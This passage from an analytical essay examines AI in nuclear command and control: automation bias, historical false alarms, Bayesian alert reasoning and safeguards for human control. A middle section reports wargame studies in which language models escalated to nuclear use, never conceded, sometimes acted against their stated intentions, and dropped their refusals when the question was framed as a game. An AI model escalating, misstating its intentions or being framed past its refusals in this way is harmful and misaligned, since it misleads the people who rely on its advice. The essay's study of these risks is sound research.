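2. In the worst case he has only minutes.
3. Neither he nor his advisers can inspect the filter in that time.
4. People who are short of time and cannot check a machine tend to accept its output.

If all four hold, the President may approve what a machine has in effect chosen. Without a test for "in effect", this conclusion would apply to every instrument he relies on. A reasonable test is that a program has made the choice if a different output would have led to a different order and nobody had a real chance to notice that the output was wrong. A broken radar could also meet this test, so the problem existed before AI.

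The President depends on filtered information, because computers already process the satellite data before any analyst sees them. It is less clear how much of this filtering AI does or soon will do. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, thinks people in this debate usually look for AI in too few places. Intelligence software, conventional sensors and planning tools outside NC3 also shape what leaders believe in a crisis, and an error in one program can pass into the next. He fears that this will create "false confidence in the information", and that leaders may not know AI helped produce it.

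Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, in which he proposed doing exactly that for network defense. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes Cotton's successor, Correll, as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Correll was talking about analyzing large streams of data and may not have meant warning or launch systems, but his statement makes Shanahan's indirect route look more likely.

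Time is short in Blair's half-hour scenario but much less so in a slower regional war. Even then, more time helps only if somebody uses it to check the intelligence. Agahi gives an example from conventional war. On 28 February 2026, during a campaign against Iran in which the US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify targets, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. She treats the strike, which was not a response to missiles half an hour away, as a warning about acting on assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence.

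The claim about inspection is true of the President, but Presidents have never inspected radars either, and other people can check the filter. Engineers can test it years before a crisis, and an analyst can catch its mistake with a second sensor without understanding how it works. The claim matters if the testing was poor and the second source had passed through the same software. In that case, as Shanahan warns, a real crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

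That leaves the tendency to accept a machine's output, for which there is both historical and experimental evidence.

### What stopped the false alarms

On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, though the President was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, learned that none had detected a missile, and called off the alarm within minutes.

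False missile warnings appeared on the screens again on 3 and 6 June 1980, this time because a faulty computer chip put stray digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The count changed erratically and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later told of a night call reporting 2,200 missiles, which another call corrected about a minute before he planned to phone Carter. June 1980 fits his story better than the 1979 alarm it is usually linked to, because that alarm happened in the morning.

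The Soviet case was closer. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not wait for ground radars, which would have needed several more minutes to detect real missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. He later admitted that he had not been sure.

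In the American cases, a source independent of the faulty computer exposed the mistake. Petrov had no such source and relied on his own idea of how a war would begin, which was not in the data. Agahi draws the same distinction between detecting a launch and judging whether it is a threat, a judgment that takes political and military context that software may lack.

In 1980, an AI program built to look for faults might have flagged the impossible counts before anyone woke Brzezinski. But the best clue was that the screens disagreed, and a program that merged everything into one picture could have hidden that clue. The officers also had good reason to be suspicious, because the system had failed seven months before. Staff who have worked for twenty years with a program that has never visibly failed would have much less reason to be suspicious.

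### How much to believe an alert

Petrov's reasoning can be put mathematically. How far to believe an alert depends on the quality of the detector and also on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance that the attack is real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance, before the alert, that an attack is under way, d is the chance that the detector notices a real attack, and f is the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack.

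Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and that a detector notices 99.9 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 peaceful days, or about once in 274 years. That false alarm rate would be far lower than that of the American system of 1979–80, which had three serious false alarms in seven months. Over ten million days there would be about ten attacks and 100 false alarms, so about 9 percent of alerts would be real.

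| Situation, with invented numbers | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day, one detector raises an alert | 9% |
| Ordinary day, a second, equally good detector with fully independent errors agrees | 99.99% |
| Ordinary day, the second detector agrees, but shared software makes it repeat one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 50% |
| Severe crisis, prior chance of attack one in 1,000, one alert | 99% |

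Running satellite and radar data through the same program means the two sources are no longer independent, which could reduce how certain the President can be from 99.99 to 50 percent.

The crisis figure suggests that an alert may deserve belief during a war even if the same alert would not in peacetime. But the figure depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, which is probably also higher in a crisis, when there are more conventional missiles in the air and more attempts to jam or deceive sensors. If false alarms became a hundred times more common, the figure would fall from 99 percent to 50 percent.

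No detector can determine how likely an attack was before the warning came in, because there are no past cases from which to estimate it. If a screen read "99 percent confident," that figure would either omit this prior probability or rely on somebody's guess, and a President with seven minutes to decide is unlikely to ask which.

### How readily people follow a machine

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, saw pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then got advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still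 in testing. The comparison group, 702 young people from nine countries with some university education, had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those shares understate the problem, because the AI was right in many of the rounds. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Most people therefore did not simply obey the AI, and the premise about acceptance is too strong if it means that they usually would. But a weaker premise is enough, because even the cadets' rate of about one in twelve is high when the subject is a nuclear attack.

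Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that distrust of algorithms was more common than excessive trust. Both percentages are probably too high, because they count anyone who did not switch after correct advice. That would include people who were already right, since the number of rounds in the calculation is about equal to all the easy rounds with AI advice.

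Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. The researchers see this as sensible trust. It is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Officers told that a warning program had passed years of tests would presumably trust it more too, even when it was wrong.

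Earlier research suggests that people become less careful when automation is reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Nuclear warning software would be right nearly every day, because usually nothing happens. Knowledge of AI helps, but its effect isn't linear. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults, found that excessive trust appeared among people who knew a little about AI and leveled off among those who knew more.

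The West Point experiment cannot settle the nuclear case. The cadets were volunteers aged about 22, and their mistakes had no consequences. A four-star general might be more careful, or more used to relying on staff and machines to sort things out. The experiment measured only what happens when people follow bad advice. It could not measure what happens when people do nothing because a machine gave no warning, which is the danger in case A if a filter deletes the track of a real missile.

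Software can also weaken human control by reducing the number of people who might catch an error, even if a human stays in the loop. Such experiments miss this effect. With the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon program for finding targets, twenty soldiers reportedly matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

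At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened in three games, and a model chose it in only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, but a rule that simulated accidents replaced it with full-scale war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of other details in those scenarios. Still, a model that shows restraint in a test without time pressure might give very different advice when time is short.

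The widely repeated 95 percent figure is easily misread as the chance that an AI would recommend nuclear use in a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions and found much lower rates. It used 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

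The length of a game explains part of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice independently had a 1.9 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include nuclear use. The rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure on the players, who have territory to win, a rival who escalates and, in some scenarios, a warning that the opportunity may not come again.

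The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models were most inclined to nuclear options when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Touchent, put nine models in a game where one country could win by destroying the other, and changed only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike but answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game, so their refusals would be a poor safeguard.

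Older studies found broadly similar results. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented nations, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts. Those models are now obsolete, and companies have also released successors to the models in Payne's study, so we can't assume that any of these percentages apply to AI in general.

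None of these simulations had a real chain of command. The models did not read satellite data, no lawyer or general argued with them, and no President decided what to do with their advice. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial" and writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects to such studies on similar grounds, arguing that governments have good reasons never to delegate a launch. Its author expects AI to make war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and speed instead.

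The objection is fair, but the results are still relevant to case B, where software drafts or ranks strike options. A program that behaved like Payne's models might leave concessions off the list or put them at the bottom, and the President would choose freely from what remained. None of these studies tested how much that matters, which would require giving experienced officers a model's advice in a realistic exercise.

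### Replies to the argument

The best reply is that AI could strengthen human control by giving people better information sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* accepts that faster processing of satellite and radar data could leave decision-makers more time. A program that identified a faulty chip in seconds would have spared the officers of 1980 a dangerous few minutes. But Kimball warns in his July remarks that the speed AI makes possible may endanger oversight of key decisions and of "the plans that support them".

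People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under stress. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study followed advice from a supposed human analyst almost as often as advice from an AI, which suggests that some apparent automation bias is ordinary deference to an adviser.

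But human mistakes have the advantage that different people tend to make different ones. Copies of the same program in every command post would make the same error at the same moment, and their agreement would look like confirmation. This is a reason to vary the people and programs that do the checking, not to prefer an exhausted analyst to a good program. Shanahan accepts that AI will outperform people at more and more tasks and that people will stay fallible, but denies that this makes AI the right answer everywhere. Herbert Lin takes a similar middle position in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He sees opportunities in planning and predictive maintenance but would put avoiding catastrophe and preserving human judgment first.

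The third reply is that if China or Russia uses AI to understand a crisis faster, the United States may feel compelled to do the same. Peters wants language models to forecast an adversary's reactions, but also cites Payne's 95 percent as a reason to leave the decisions to people. These positions are consistent because a model could predict leaders well and still make reckless decisions.

But Payne's results on forecasting are not encouraging. In open-ended games the models predicted each other fairly well. Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000. The forecasts were least reliable near deadlines, when Peters would most want them, and some failed badly. In the final turn of one game, Gemini noted its opponent's record of bluffing and forecast a conventional attack, but the opponent, GPT-5.2, chose an expanded nuclear campaign. Forecasts of human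 leaders could be better or worse, and nobody has published a test that would show which.

Competition gives the United States more reason to match a rival's accuracy than its speed. American submarines would survive a first strike, so a President does not have to decide as fast as an adversary's computer. Hurrying is also risky because, as Shanahan points out, even the belief that a country is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilizing.

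### Making control checkable

A promise of human control is worth more if somebody can check it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad principle into "operational safeguards". Congressional staff and inspectors general with security clearances are the obvious people to check, since the public will never see most of the evidence.

| Safeguard | What an assessor would look for | What secrecy hides |
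|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | Analysts can open the satellite and radar reports separately, and no single program processes both | Which software handles which data, and how often it has failed |
| AI kept apart from launch functions | No AI program has a connection through which it could write, authenticate or send an order | Network designs and launch procedures |
| Testing and red-teaming | Repeated tests with deadlines, faulty sensors and forged data, and a named official who can stop deployment | Test results and known weaknesses |
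| Training | Exercises in which the software is wrong, with records of who noticed | How staff and senior leaders performed |
| Longer decision time | Plans that do not depend on launching before warheads land, and measured times from exercises | War plans and real timelines |
| Shared definitions | The same text from each government, with a list of steps that need a person | Whether either side follows it |

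Independent sensors deserve priority because they protect against errors that nobody predicted. The United States already requires two types of sensor, so the task is to stop new software from undermining that rule. An assessor could confirm from design documents in a few weeks that the software does not undermine it.

Separating AI from launch functions would address cases C and D, in which software relays an order or launches without one. That separation can fail by accident, as it did in the 1979 alarm, when exercise data reached the live system. Separation matters more with AI agents. Shanahan thinks it will be far harder to enforce limits on an agent than to give it a task, so having no connection to launch functions is safer than telling the agent not to use one. But separation would not address cases A and B. War on the Rocks published the same criticism of the whole debate, that avoiding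 a machine takeover of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of an unintended launch.

Based on their experiments, Jensen and colleagues recommend testing a model by asking the same question repeatedly, shuffling the options, changing the countries and checking whether the list omits answers the model would have given. Payne's results suggest that testers should also vary the deadline. In red-teaming, people deliberately attack a system, for example by feeding it forged data, which is one of the dangers Kimball lists. Good results would still leave doubt because, in Shanahan's view, no current simulation captures all of NC3 in a crisis.

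Shanahan also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, and an assessor could check for the disclosure in the briefing papers. The disclosure should list the program's known failures, because the cadets' reaction to the words "extensive testing" suggests that a flattering description would do harm.

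Experimental evidence from West Point gives some support for training, though Kahn and colleagues did not prove that training caused the cadets' better results. The obvious exercise would have the software delete a real missile without alerting anyone, because nobody has measured that mistake. It would also have to include the people at the top. Officers can train every week, but a President has many other duties and is the only person in the chain of command whom nobody can order to practice.

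More time to decide would undercut the argument's most important premise, whatever software the Pentagon installs. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urges nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. But silo-based missiles might not survive if the President waits to launch them, and Congress requires 400 of them, so the pressure to decide quickly will probably remain. The association also wants military officials to report regularly on AI-assisted tools in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Classified reports and audits would be possible now, without any change in strategy.

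Shared definitions are the hardest to check. Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 agreement with the United States on human control a "valuable first step" and say much work remains. Bessent's word after Shenzhen, "involved", is even looser than "control". *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) finds both Washington and Beijing opaque about AI in their systems and attributes this to competition.

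A useful definition of human control could be short. It might require a person with the authority to refuse, at least one source of information that the software has not processed, and enough time to compare that source with the software's output. Publishing the definition would reveal no targets, codes or network designs. Neither China nor the United States could verify that the other complied, but American officers and members of Congress would have a definite standard for judging a new program.
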